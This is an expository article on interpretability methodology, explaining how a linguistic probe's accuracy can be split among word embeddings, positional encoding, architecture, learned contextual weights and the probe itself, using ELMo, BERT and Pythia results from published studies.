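# How much of a probe's accuracy comes from word embeddings, position information, architecture and learned contextual weights

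## What can a probe's accuracy come from?

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on a neural network's internal vectors to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. The network's weights stay frozen while the probe trains. Researchers use probes to find out what information the vectors hold. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on static word vectors and may be the earliest.

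Part-of-speech tagging is the standard example. Each word in a sentence gets a grammatical label. In "Soon she was running the office", "she" is a pronoun and "office" is a noun. To probe for this, a researcher runs many hand-labelled sentences through the network, collects each word's vector at one layer, and trains a classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the vectors. The probe's accuracy is the share of words it labels correctly in sentences it wasn't trained on. In Belinkov's notation, a model f produces the vector f_l(x) for input x at layer l, and a probe g maps that vector to a property z. He points out that the accuracy depends on g and its training data as well as on f.

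That dependence matters when someone reads a score as a finding about pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained part-of-speech probes on LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, which read a sentence one word at a time), using Wall Street Journal text with 45 possible tags. The probe reached 96.9% on an LSTM language model pretrained on 63 million sentences and 93.7% on an untrained LSTM with random weights. Giving each word its most frequent tag, without using a network, scored 89.9%.

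| Probe's training data | LSTM | Layer 0 (embeddings) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Most-frequent-tag rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences | Untrained | 90.2 | 93.7 | 90.5 | 89.9 |
| All sentences | Pretrained | 90.6 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| 1% of sentences | Untrained | 79.1 | 74.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| 1% of sentences | Pretrained | 89.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 81.8 |

Most of the 96.9% is available without pretraining, so the score alone doesn't show that pretraining taught the LSTM grammar. But the lower half of the table makes it hard to conclude that pretraining taught it none. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training set to 1%, the layer-1 gap between the pretrained and untrained LSTMs grew from 3 points to about 20, even though neither LSTM had changed. Interpreting these results requires knowing which parts of a network a word passes through and what information each part could give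 the probe.

### One token's path through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "running" is a token in the sentence above.

The model looks up each token in a table that has one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. That row is the token's input embedding, or layer 0. Pretraining sets the numbers, but a token gets the same row in every sentence. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) gives the example of "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog", which have the same embeddings even though the biter differs.

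The model also needs the token's position, and any method of supplying it is called positional encoding. BERT and GPT-2, two early and much-probed transformers, add a learned vector for each position, so "running" starts as its own embedding plus the vector for position 4. Many newer models, such as Llama, add no position vector at layer 0 and instead rotate certain vectors inside the attention step by an angle that grows with the token's position.

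The token then passes through a stack of blocks. These are the contextual layers, the layers above the embeddings that combine information from several tokens, and their learned parameters are the contextual weights. Each block has two steps:

- Attention computes three vectors for every token, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's current vector by three learned matrices. The model takes the dot product of the query for "running" with the key of each token it can see, and turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The weighted average of the values, after one more matrix, is the output. No other step moves information from one token to another.
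- The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It expands the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the original size.

Neither step overwrites the token's vector. The model adds each output to what was there before, so that after L blocks the vector is, apart from rescaling,

h_L = h_0 + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2 + … + a_L + m_L

where h_0 is the layer-0 vector and a and m are the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers. This running sum is the residual stream, and it is normally what a probe reads. The embedding is still a term in the sum at layer 12 or layer 40, and it would still be there if every a and m came from random matrices. A good score deep in the network may therefore owe a lot to the lookup table at the bottom. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained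 linear probes to recover the input token from each layer of recent Llama and Gemma models. Recovery was easiest in the earliest layers, worst around mid-depth, and partly back in later layers before it fell again near the end.

ELMo, a 2018 model used in many experiments on this subject, has two LSTM layers on top of a layer 0 that builds each word's vector from its characters, without using context. An LSTM carries a state vector along the sentence and updates it at each word, and ELMo does this in both directions. It needs no positional encoding, because word order enters through the order of the updates.

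### Five sources, and a sentence for each

A correct tag can come from the embeddings, the positional encoding, the architecture, the contextual weights, or the probe together with its training data. Each of these would be enough on its own, or nearly enough, for some sentences.

The word "encyclopedia" is a noun wherever it occurs, and pretraining tends to place its embedding near those of other nouns. A probe could therefore label it correctly even if the word was missing from the probe's training data. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia et al., 2019) tested how accurate a probe can be without context by training a lexical baseline, a probe that uses only context-independent word vectors. With ELMo's layer 0, the baseline scored 90.4 on part-of-speech tagging, compared with 96.7 for the full model. These are F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false labels.

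In a collection of instructions where every sentence opens with a verb, a probe could label "close" in "Close the window" as a verb using only the fact that it is the first word.

Architecture is the least obvious source of a probe's accuracy, but it can contribute even when the network is untrained. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses "love" as an example of a word that can be a noun or a verb. In "They love music", an untrained layer mixes some information about "they" into the vector for "love", and in "Their love of music" it mixes in some information about "their". The mixing is arbitrary, but it gives "love" a different vector in each sentence. Given enough labelled examples, a probe can learn which vector goes with which tag.

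Showing the contribution of the contextual weights requires a harder sentence, such as "The old man the boats." Here "man" is a verb, although its embedding and the two words before it suggest a noun. It must be a verb because the clause has no other. If a probe tags this "man" correctly, the learned contextual weights are the most likely reason. They would still depend on the embeddings, because the weights were pretrained together with one particular set and may do little with any other.

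Finally, accuracy can come from the probe itself. Suppose it has to tag "walk" in "I walk to work", and its training sentences include "walk" many times, nearly always as a verb. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how a probe can then learn to map that word's vector directly to the tag "verb". This works with any distinctive vector, even a random one. Zhang and Bowman's table shows the effect, with untrained embeddings scoring 90.2% against 89.9% for the most-frequent-tag rule.

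In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured a probe's capacity to memorize words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could score well only by memorizing words. On ELMo's first LSTM layer, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which is 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the linear one. The probes are nearly tied on real tags, so that accuracy alone doesn't show how much more easily the first one memorizes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that "love" always has the same tag under such a scheme, which makes the control task unlike real tagging.

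A simpler control, common in recent work, randomizes the label of each example separately. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe trained to read a reasoning model's final answer from its internal vectors scored 87.98% on real labels, and an identical probe scored 28.24% on random ones. The low score suggests that leaks and imbalanced classes don't explain the probe's accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about whether the probe learned the task by itself. When each example's label is random, there is no rule to learn, so even a very powerful probe will score near chance on new examples. Hewitt and Liang's control is a more demanding test because its fixed random tags follow a rule that a probe can learn.

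### The eight cells

Three of the five sources are parts of the model that a researcher can randomize separately: the embeddings (E), the positional encoding (P) and the contextual weights (C). Each letter is 1 if its part is pretrained and 0 if it is randomized, and A(E, P, C) is the probe's accuracy on each of the eight resulting models.

| Cell | Model under the probe |
|---|---|
| A(1, 1, 1) | The intact pretrained model |
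| A(1, 1, 0) | Random contextual weights, the rest pretrained |
| A(1, 0, 1) | Random positional encoding, the rest pretrained |
| A(0, 1, 1) | Random embeddings, the rest pretrained |
| A(1, 0, 0) | Only the embeddings pretrained |
| A(0, 1, 0) | Only the positional encoding pretrained |
| A(0, 0, 1) | Only the contextual weights pretrained |
| A(0, 0, 0) | Everything random |

The six cells between the top and bottom rows are hybrid models, in which some parts keep their pretrained weights and the others are random. Tenney and colleagues built one from ELMo by keeping layer 0 and randomizing every weight above it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) did the same with pythia-160m, a small open transformer, and *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) did so with current architectures including Qwen 3.5. All three belong in cell A(1, 1, 0) because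 they keep the embeddings and randomize the weights above them.

A randomized embedding table still gives each token a distinct vector, so E = 0 removes what pretraining stored about words but keeps their identity. Some positional encodings are fixed formulas with no learned parameters, and for those P = 1 means keeping the encoding used in pretraining. How one draws the random numbers also affects the result. Each cell refers to one layer, and at layer 0 C makes no difference because no contextual layer has run yet.

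The architecture and the probe have no letter because they are the same in all eight cells. They affect every score, including A(0, 0, 0). The architecture contribution is how much contextual layers with random weights raise or lower accuracy. Measuring it requires comparing layers, from layer 0 upwards, with C held at 0.

The usual control for a probing experiment is a fully random copy of the model. It gives the difference A(1, 1, 1) − A(0, 0, 0), which compares the top and bottom rows of the grid and skips the six in between. An LSTM has no P to switch, so its grid has only four cells. Zhang and Bowman's layer-1 scores fill two of them, with 96.7 when everything is pretrained and 93.7 when everything is random. Those scores are compatible with very different results in the other two cells, as some invented numbers show. If pretrained embeddings under random LSTM layers scored 96.6, the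 embeddings would be enough to close almost the whole gap. If that hybrid scored 93.8 and pretrained LSTM layers over random embeddings scored 96.6, the gain would come almost entirely from the contextual weights. If both hybrids scored 93.7, neither part would help without the other. A transformer leaves six cells open rather than two, and even with a full grid, the accuracy may not divide neatly into shares.

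### Decodable, pretrained, computed

People draw at least three different conclusions from a successful probe, and each needs its own comparison.

The weakest conclusion is that the property is decodable, meaning that this probe can read it from these vectors. This requires A(1, 1, 1) to exceed both chance and the accuracy the probe could reach by itself. A stronger conclusion is that pretraining put the property there, which requires A(1, 1, 1) to exceed A(0, 0, 0). The strongest is that the contextual layers compute the property. This requires A(1, 1, 1) to exceed both A(1, 1, 0) at the same layer and the lexical baseline. The lexical baseline is needed because random layers can blur information that the embeddings already held, so learned layers might score higher than random ones only because they preserve it.

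In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the best emotion probe, at layer 11 of a language model, reached 63.6% accuracy against a chance level of 10.0%, so emotion is clearly decodable. But a probe on the embedding layer scored 54.5%, and a plain regression on weighted word counts, with no neural network, scored 54.6%. The words alone therefore seem to account for most of the accuracy, and it is doubtful how much of the 54.5% needed pretraining. The other 9.1 points at layer 11 may reflect something that the contextual layers learned to compute, or untrained mixing of neighbouring words might have produced some of them. Only the A(1, 1, 0) cell could distinguish these explanations, and it is not among the paper's baselines.

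Griffiths and Musolesi make a similar separation. They call information decodable when a linear probe can extract it from a frozen model, and emergent when it is in the pretrained transformer weights. They probed for semantic roles, or who did what to whom. Their largest model scored 44.7 F1 with pretrained blocks and 26.1 with random blocks. In both conditions, they trained the token embeddings on the task along with the probe. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of pretraining the blocks, but the scores don't fit any cell of the grid because the embeddings are neither pretrained nor random. For this reason, they also ran probes without training the embeddings.

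No cell shows whether the model uses the property to produce its output. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing, because the probe is trained separately from the model and a property can be easy to read from a vector without affecting the model's predictions. Testing whether the model uses the property requires changing the vectors, for example by removing the property and checking whether the output changes.

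## How much accuracy remains when the embeddings are kept and the contextual layers are randomized?

Most of the accuracy usually remains. In the most common hybrid model, cell A(1, 1, 0) of the grid, only the contextual layers are random. Voita and Titov built one from ELMo in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) and trained a part-of-speech probe on its first LSTM layer. The probe scored 95.7%, compared with 97.8% on the same layer of the intact model.

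Those two scores don't show what the random layer did with the embeddings it received. For that, a researcher also needs the score of a probe on layer 0 alone, which was 91.3% here. Subtracting the scores from one another gives three differences:

| Difference | Part-of-speech example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Random layers minus layer 0 | 95.7 − 91.3 = 4.4 | The architecture contribution |
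| Pretrained minus random layers | 97.8 − 95.7 = 2.1 | What the learned contextual weights add compared with random ones |
| Pretrained minus layer 0 | 97.8 − 91.3 = 6.5 | Everything the contextual layers add, learned or not |

The difference between pretrained and layer 0 is always the sum of the other two differences. On this task, an untrained LSTM layer provides about two-thirds of it (4.4 of 6.5 points). However, the probe was helped by a large training set of more than two million labelled words. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data to 1%, their untrained LSTM fell much further behind.

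### ELMo on a range of tasks

Voita and Titov took their design from Tenney and colleagues, who replaced every matrix within and between ELMo's LSTM layers with a random orthonormal matrix. The columns of a square orthonormal matrix have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so multiplying a vector by the matrix rotates or reflects it without changing its length.

The probe receives the vectors for one or two marked phrases and predicts a label. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", it receives the vectors for "burst" and "pressure" and should predict Cause-Effect. It doesn't receive the vector for "caused", so information about that word can reach it only through the contextual layers. The lexical baseline is therefore a strict test of how well the label can be predicted from the marked words alone.

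In Tenney and colleagues' experiments, the lexical baseline averaged 75.4 F1 across all tasks and full ELMo averaged 84.4. The version with random orthonormal weights did significantly better than the lexical baseline, but they attribute over 70% of full ELMo's improvement to the learned weights. That leaves less than 3 of the 9 points for the random layers.

Voita and Titov reran seven of the tasks and published the scores for each layer separately. These are the accuracies on ELMo's first LSTM layer, with a last column calculated from them:

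| Task | Layer 0 | Random | Pretrained | Random layer's share of the gain over layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 68% |
| Constituents (noun phrase, verb phrase, etc.) | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 16% |
| Dependencies (subject of, object of, etc.) | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 72% |
| Entities (person, organization, etc.) | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 44% |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 31% |
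| Coreference (do two phrases refer to the same thing?) | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 27% |
| Relations (Cause-Effect, etc.) | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 69% |

The random layer improved on layer 0 in every task, by 0.8 to 13.3 points. The largest improvement was on relations, and the "burst" sentence suggests why. If the random LSTM leaves some trace of "caused" in the vector for "pressure", that vector contains most of the information needed to identify the relation. Consistent with this, Tenney and colleagues recovered more than 70% of full ELMo's advantage on relations just by giving their lexical baseline a plain list of the words in the sentence.

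Over the seven tasks, the random layer provides about half of the total gain, well above the share of less than 30% that Tenney and colleagues' result implies. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Tenney and colleagues measured F1 on a slightly different set of tasks, and their probe chose labels differently. Their probe also took a weighted sum of all three ELMo layers as input, with weights it learned for each task, so it could avoid any damage the random layers do by putting nearly all its weight on layer 0. Probing one layer at a time, as Voita and Titov did, would reveal such damage.

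Even within Voita and Titov's experiment, the random layer's share depends on the measure. They propose replacing accuracy with codelength, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A shorter code means that the labels are easier to learn from the vectors. They calculate an online code, by training the probe on growing portions of the data and measuring how badly each version predicts the next portion, and a variational code, which is the number of bits needed to describe the probe and its errors. On the first LSTM layer, both codes are shorter with pretrained weights than with random ones for all seven tasks. But for constituents, the random layer achieves 12% of the pretrained layer's saving by the online code and 53% by the variational code. For coreference, the online code is longer with the random layer than with layer 0 (65 kilobits against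 60), while the variational code is shorter (54.5 against 57.4). A claim such as "half of ELMo's gain needs no training" is therefore incomplete without the measure and the task.

The pretrained score minus the layer 0 score also depends on how good layer 0 is. Tenney and colleagues also tested CoVe, an LSTM trained on translation whose layer 0 is an older set of static word vectors. On constituents, CoVe rose from 56.1 to 81.6 F1, while ELMo rose only from 69.1 to 84.6. CoVe's contextual layers might look better by this comparison, although its final score is lower, because ELMo's layer 0 left less to gain. Tenney and colleagues suggest that building word vectors from characters may help ELMo's layer 0 handle word endings and other parts of words.

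### What one or two neighbours can do

Random weights are one way to give a probe some context without pretraining. Tenney and colleagues also tried a convolutional network (CNN), which calculates a new vector for each word from the layer-0 vectors in a small window around it. They trained the CNN together with the probe, on the task's labels.

A window with one neighbour on each side closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, averaged over tasks, and a window with two closed 79%. These results are compatible with the finding that ELMo's learned weights account for over 70% of the gain. That finding measures how much of the gain needs learned weights, while the window results measure how much needs only nearby words, so the percentages don't have to add up to 100.

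On the constituents task, for example, the CNN with two neighbours on each side matched full ELMo, while Voita and Titov's random layer achieved only 16% of the accuracy gain. So the necessary information is in the neighbouring words, which an LSTM with random weights can also access. Its mixture of those words is probably hard for the probe to use.

The CNN results also show that learned weights may beat random ones by a wide margin on constituents without contributing anything that a small window couldn't learn from the labels. For evidence that they contribute more, Tenney and colleagues looked at words that are far apart. In dependency labelling, the probe has to name the grammatical relation between a word and its head, the word it depends on. The scores of both the CNNs and the random LSTMs fell quickly as the distance between the two words grew, while full ELMo lost only 7 F1 points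 between adjacent pairs and pairs eight words apart.

The CNNs also fell further short of ELMo on coreference and on less central semantic roles, such as purpose or cause. ELMo's gain over layer 0 was smaller for those roles: 8.8 points, compared with 19.0 for core roles such as the doer of an action. The contextual layers add less on these tasks, but a larger share of what they add seems to come from distant words.

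### Parse trees

The embeddings provided most of the accuracy in the labelling tasks, but they provide much less when a probe has to reconstruct a whole parse tree. A parse tree links each word in a sentence to its head. In "the dog bit the child", the links are the–dog, dog–bit, bit–child and the–child. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "dog" and "child" are two links apart.

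Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, trained a linear probe to recover these distances. The probe is a matrix B that transforms each word's vector h, and training adjusts B so that the squared distance between two transformed vectors,

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²,

comes as close as possible to the tree distance between words i and j. To turn the predictions into a tree, Hewitt and Manning connected all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. The score is the percentage of correct links, ignoring their direction and leaving out punctuation.

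They compared pretrained ELMo with four baselines on English newspaper text:

| Vectors | Correct links | Correct root |
|---|---|---|
| None (every word linked to the next one) | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's layer 0 | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Distance-weighted average of layer 0 | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| Random LSTM over layer 0 | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| Pretrained ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0% | 86.5% |

Layer 0 does far worse on links than the simple chain, which uses no vectors. ELMo's layer-0 vectors contain no information about a word's position, so both copies of "the" in the example have the same vector. The predicted distance between them is therefore zero, and the reconstructed tree always incorrectly links them.

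The distance-weighted average fixes this without a neural network. It replaces each word's vector with an average over the whole sentence, in which a word's weight halves with each step away from the position being computed. Neighbouring words then have similar vectors, and the two copies of "the" differ because their neighbours differ. This raises the score by 24.9 points.

Adding a random bidirectional LSTM with the same number of dimensions as ELMo's raises the score for correct links by 33.0 points over the embeddings alone, about twice the 17.2 points that separate the random LSTM from the pretrained one. Of the 33.0 points, 22.1 only bring the score up to that of a chain linking each word to the next, so the gain doesn't show that parsing depends mostly on architecture. Hewitt and Manning inspected the random LSTM's trees and found mostly simple departures from a chain. A layer can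 therefore raise this score a lot just by passing on word order.

The table's last column shows how often each method finds the root, the word at the top of the tree ("bit" in the example sentence). For this, Hewitt and Manning trained a second linear probe to predict each word's depth, which is the number of links between it and the root. A chain rarely finds the root, but layer 0 finds it in over half of all sentences, perhaps because it reveals which words are likely to be verbs. The random LSTM scores 10.1 points higher than layer 0, and the pretrained one scores another 22.1 points higher. The random LSTM therefore provides less than a third of the gain on roots, compared with about two-thirds of the gain on links, with the same embeddings and text.

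Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, repeated the link experiment with a transformer that had learned from text in 104 languages. Their hybrid is a moment-matched redraw: they replaced the weights of the contextual layers with draws from a normal distribution that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They kept the token embeddings and the position vectors. Averaged over 11 languages, the hybrid recovered 52.9% of links and the pretrained model 76.8%. These are some of the individual results:

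| Language | Chain | Random layers | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 |
| French | 46.4 | 61.2 | 81.3 |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 |
| Farsi | 52.6 | 43.2 | 70.7 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 66.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 47.9 | 52.9 | 76.8 |

In four of the languages (the fourth is Indonesian), the hybrid did worse than the chain, even though its position vectors were intact. The random layers may not have destroyed the word-order information, because the probe trains on the distances between all pairs of words, while the percentage of correct links depends only on which words end up connected. Chi and colleagues warn that this score is insufficient by itself. They also calculated how well the predicted distances rank all the word pairs in a sentence, and by that measure the hybrid beat the chain in all 11 languages.

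The 52.9% can't be divided between the embeddings and the random layers because the experiment has no layer-0 score. Chi and colleagues left it out because Hewitt and Manning had found that word vectors without context were a weak baseline. But ELMo's layer 0 was weak on links because it contained no positions, while multilingual BERT's layer 0 contains them once the model has added its position vectors. A probe on those vectors might do about as well as the hybrid, or much worse. Chi and colleagues report that the hybrid performed about equally well at every layer, as did Voita and Titov's random ELMo. That would fit with random layers changing their input little, but only a comparison with layer 0 could test it.

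To see what information the probe's space contained, Chi and colleagues also took pairs of grammatically linked words, subtracted one word's transformed vector from the other's, and plotted the differences. With the pretrained model, English and French pairs with the same grammatical relation tended to cluster together, although the probe was trained without the names of the relations. With the hybrid, the clearest clusters belonged to individual words, such as English "for" and French "pour", and the two languages overlapped little. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that such plots can mislead, but these suggest that much of the information that survives in the hybrid is word identity, and that the similarity in how the two languages' grammar is represented depends on the learned weights.

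### Place names in Pythia

Random layers raised the probe's accuracy in the experiments above that included layer 0, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a case in which they lowered it. The probe is a linear regression that predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the average of the residual-stream vectors of its name's tokens in pythia-160m. The place names come from Gurnee and Tegmark's search for a "world model" inside language models.

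The score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the regression accounts for. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average location scores 0. Layer 0 scored about 0.45, so the token embeddings contain a good deal of geographic information before any block has run. A token such as "San", which is common in place names in California and Latin America, probably helps.

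The experiment then kept the embeddings fixed and randomized the weights of all the transformer blocks 100 times, giving a distribution of scores to compare with the pretrained model's. By the last layer, the average R² had fallen to about 0.38. This puts the architecture contribution at about −0.07, presumably because the random blocks add terms unrelated to geography to the residual stream. The probe could still recover most of the geographic information in the embeddings after the last random block.

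In the final layers, the pretrained model did better than the random versions by about 25 standard deviations (the Z-score), a difference far too large to be due to chance in the random draws. The paper concludes that the model eventually learns to encode spatial information beyond what the embeddings contain.

The Z-score alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the pretrained model could beat the random blocks' R² of 0.38 without beating the 0.45 of the embeddings (layer 0). The size of the improvement also depends on how much the random versions vary. If their R² had a standard deviation of 0.002, a Z-score of 25 would put the pretrained model 0.05 above them, at 0.43, which is still below the embeddings. The learned blocks would then only have damaged the embeddings' geographic information less than random blocks do. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the same Z-score would put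 the pretrained model at 0.63, and the learned blocks would have added to that information.

### When the differences have opposite signs

As in the example with 0.43, whenever random layers lower the score below that of layer 0, pretrained minus random is larger than pretrained minus layer 0. If the pretrained score also falls between the other two, the first difference is positive and the second is negative.

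A pretrained layer can score higher than a random layer but lower than the embeddings. This is likely with properties of single words, because the embeddings contain them from the start and contextual layers can lose them. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a fixed random tag. Their probe scored 96.3% on ELMo's layer 0, 91.9% on the first pretrained LSTM layer and 89.4% on the second. If a hypothetical random second layer scored 85%, the pretrained one would be 4.4 points higher, and someone who calculated only that difference might report that pretraining had taught the LSTMs to identify words. But the pretrained second layer scored 6.9 points lower than layer 0, so the LSTMs would have lost some information about word identity, though less than the random layers.

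Random layers can also help more than learned ones. In Voita and Titov's coreference results, the variational codelength is 57.4 kilobits on layer 0, 56.8 on the second pretrained LSTM layer and 54.3 on the second random layer. By this measure, the pretrained layer makes the labels slightly easier to learn than layer 0 does, and the random layer makes them easier still. But accuracy on the second layer is higher with pretrained weights (92.2%) than with random ones (90.4%), and the online code also favours the pretrained weights. The variational result alone is therefore weak evidence that pretraining did any harm.

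The pretrained score minus the layer 0 score is the relevant difference when choosing between vectors from a contextual layer and vectors from the embedding table, whether the gain comes from training or from untrained mixing. The pretrained score minus the score with randomized contextual layers supports the claim that pretraining the contextual weights improved the score.

The claim that the learned layers computed the property requires both differences to be positive. The relevant gain is the smaller difference, which is the pretrained model's score minus the higher of the two baseline scores. For ELMo's parse trees, that gain is 17.2 points, compared with the 50.2 that separate pretrained ELMo from layer 0. The same rule applies to baselines that use no network, such as the chain. Chi and colleagues report each language's improvement over the better of the chain and the random layers,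 so Arabic's gain is 15.7 points, compared with 23.0 over the random layers alone.

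## What does the architecture contribute before its contextual layers learn anything?

Untrained layers raised accuracy on every ELMo task but lowered it for place names in Pythia. Both results could have the same cause. A random layer keeps most of the information in a token's vector and mixes in a little from the other tokens in the sentence. This added information can help a probe, but it can also make the token's own information harder to recover.

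### How random layers preserve a vector

A transformer with random weights preserves word embeddings mainly through its residual stream, which still contains the embedding after any number of blocks. The terms that the blocks add also keep some of the embedding's structure. If W is a d × d matrix whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, then for any vector x, the squared length ‖Wx‖² equals ‖x‖² on average, with a typical deviation of √(2/d) as a fraction of ‖x‖². For BERT's 768 dimensions, the deviation is about 5%. The same holds for the difference between two vectors, so multiplying by W roughly preserves the distances between them. If a probe could separate nouns from verbs before the multiplication, a newly trained probe can usually do it afterwards. The orthonormal matrices that Tenney and colleagues put into ELMo preserve distances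 exactly.

Feed-forward layers preserve their inputs less faithfully because they are nonlinear. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) uses a formula for random layers that set negative numbers to zero. Without bias terms, two vectors at right angles (cosine similarity 0) come out with a similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32, while identical vectors stay identical. Such a layer makes different tokens more similar without making them identical.

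Attention mixes information across tokens using weights computed from dot products between queries and keys. When small random matrices produce the queries and keys, all the dot products are close to zero, so the weights are nearly equal. For example, scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 become weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The output is then close to a plain average over the visible tokens, multiplied by a random matrix. Giorlandino and Goldt calculate a critical scale for the query and key weights, in the limit of very long sequences. Attention is approximately uniform below this scale, while above it each token attends to a few others that happen to score highly under the random weights. *Mind the Gap* (2024) finds that the attention matrix approaches uniform averaging and that, with T tokens, the matrix shrinks the signal by a factor of roughly √T in every direction but one.

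### A three-word example

In "They walk home", "walk" is a verb, and in the phrase "Their walk home" it is a noun. Suppose that the embeddings have only two dimensions:

- they = (3, 0)
- their = (−3, 0)
- walk = (0, 3)
- home = (3, 3)

A probe on layer 0 receives (0, 3) for "walk" in both cases, so it has to give the same tag. We now add one untrained attention layer with uniform weights. In this example, its random matrix is a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x).

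| Step | "They walk home" | "Their walk home" |
|---|---|---|
| "walk" at layer 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Average of the three embeddings | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| The average after the quarter turn | (−2, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| Residual sum: "walk" after the layer | (−2, 5) | (−2, 3) |

The two vectors for "walk" now differ in their second coordinate. A linear probe can label "walk" as a verb when that coordinate is above 4 and as a noun when it is below. The layer makes the difference between "they" and "their" available in the vector for "walk" without having learned any grammar.

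However, the trace is a weak clue. Swapping "they" for "their" changes the second coordinate by 2 in a three-word sentence but by only 0.2 in a 30-word sentence, because the average divides each word's contribution by the sentence length. A plain average also doesn't record word order, so in "They enjoyed the walk", the vector for "walk" contains a trace of "they" too, although "walk" is a noun. A probe needs enough examples to find the useful traces among many misleading ones, which would help explain why untrained layers do so much better when the probe has a lot of training data.

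For some tasks, a probe needs only the average of a sentence's token vectors, even when the model is random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a fully random BERT, averaged each sentence's token vectors, and trained a simple probe to tell positive from negative reviews. The probe did better than chance. Because different words have different random vectors, the average still carries some information about which words the sentence contains, and a word such as "awful" is strong evidence that the review is negative.

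### How repeated mixing blurs a word

In the example "They walk home", "home" receives the same added vector as "walk" and moves from (3, 3) to (1, 5). The difference between the two words' vectors is still (−3, 0), but the vectors now share a larger component, and their cosine similarity rises from 0.71 to 0.84. Further layers continue this process.

Giorlandino and Goldt's equations show how fast it goes. Let ρ be the average cosine similarity between two tokens in a sentence, and let s be the strength of the attention output relative to the residual connection, measured as a ratio of variances. If attention is uniform and the model rescales each vector after the addition, as BERT does, one attention layer changes ρ to

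ρ_new = ρ(1 + s) / (1 + sρ).

Each layer therefore multiplies the ratio ρ/(1 − ρ) by 1 + s. GPT-2 and most current decoders, the transformers in which each token can see only itself and earlier tokens, instead rescale a copy of the vector before attention and leave the residual stream itself alone. These values follow from the equations for a sentence that starts at ρ = 0.10, ignoring the feed-forward layers:

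| Attention layers | Rescaling after addition, s = 1 | Rescaling after addition, s = 0.1 | Rescaling before attention, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.26 | 0.89 |

At a similarity of 0.998, the tokens of a sentence point in almost the same direction, which is called rank collapse. Whether a random model reaches rank collapse within 12 layers depends heavily on s, and therefore on how the researcher draws the weights. Giorlandino and Goldt also ran untrained BERT models on short stories and measured similarities close to their predictions. Strong enough residual connections kept the tokens from becoming identical. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) adds that variation between random layers can cause a drift towards low-dimensional vectors, even if no single layer pulls the tokens together.

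A probe can still identify a word when similarity is high, but it needs more examples to do so. The component that a sentence's tokens share differs between sentences, so the probe can't remove it by subtracting a fixed amount. The vectors for "walk" therefore vary across the probe's training set, and this variation grows relative to what distinguishes "walk" from other words. For a property that the embeddings already contain, such as a place's location, the trace of other words adds little and the variation lowers accuracy. That would explain the drop in Pythia.

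### Do probes only read neighbouring words?

If an untrained layer can help a probe by passing on information about neighbouring words, a pretrained layer might do so better. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested how much pretrained vectors reveal about nearby words. They trained a probe to take a single word's vector from BERT or ELMo and name the word one, two or three places to its left or right. The probe had one hidden layer with 64 units, trained on 43,124 examples and chose among 8,282 words.

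| Word to name | ELMo layer 0 | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 | BERT's best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 85.0% | 81.5% | 72.9% | 84.8% |
| Previous word | 11.3% | 43.9% | 34.9% | 51.2% |
| Next word | 12.1% | 43.7% | 33.7% | 62.3% |
| Two places away | 7.6% | 21.5% | 15.9% | 24.2% |
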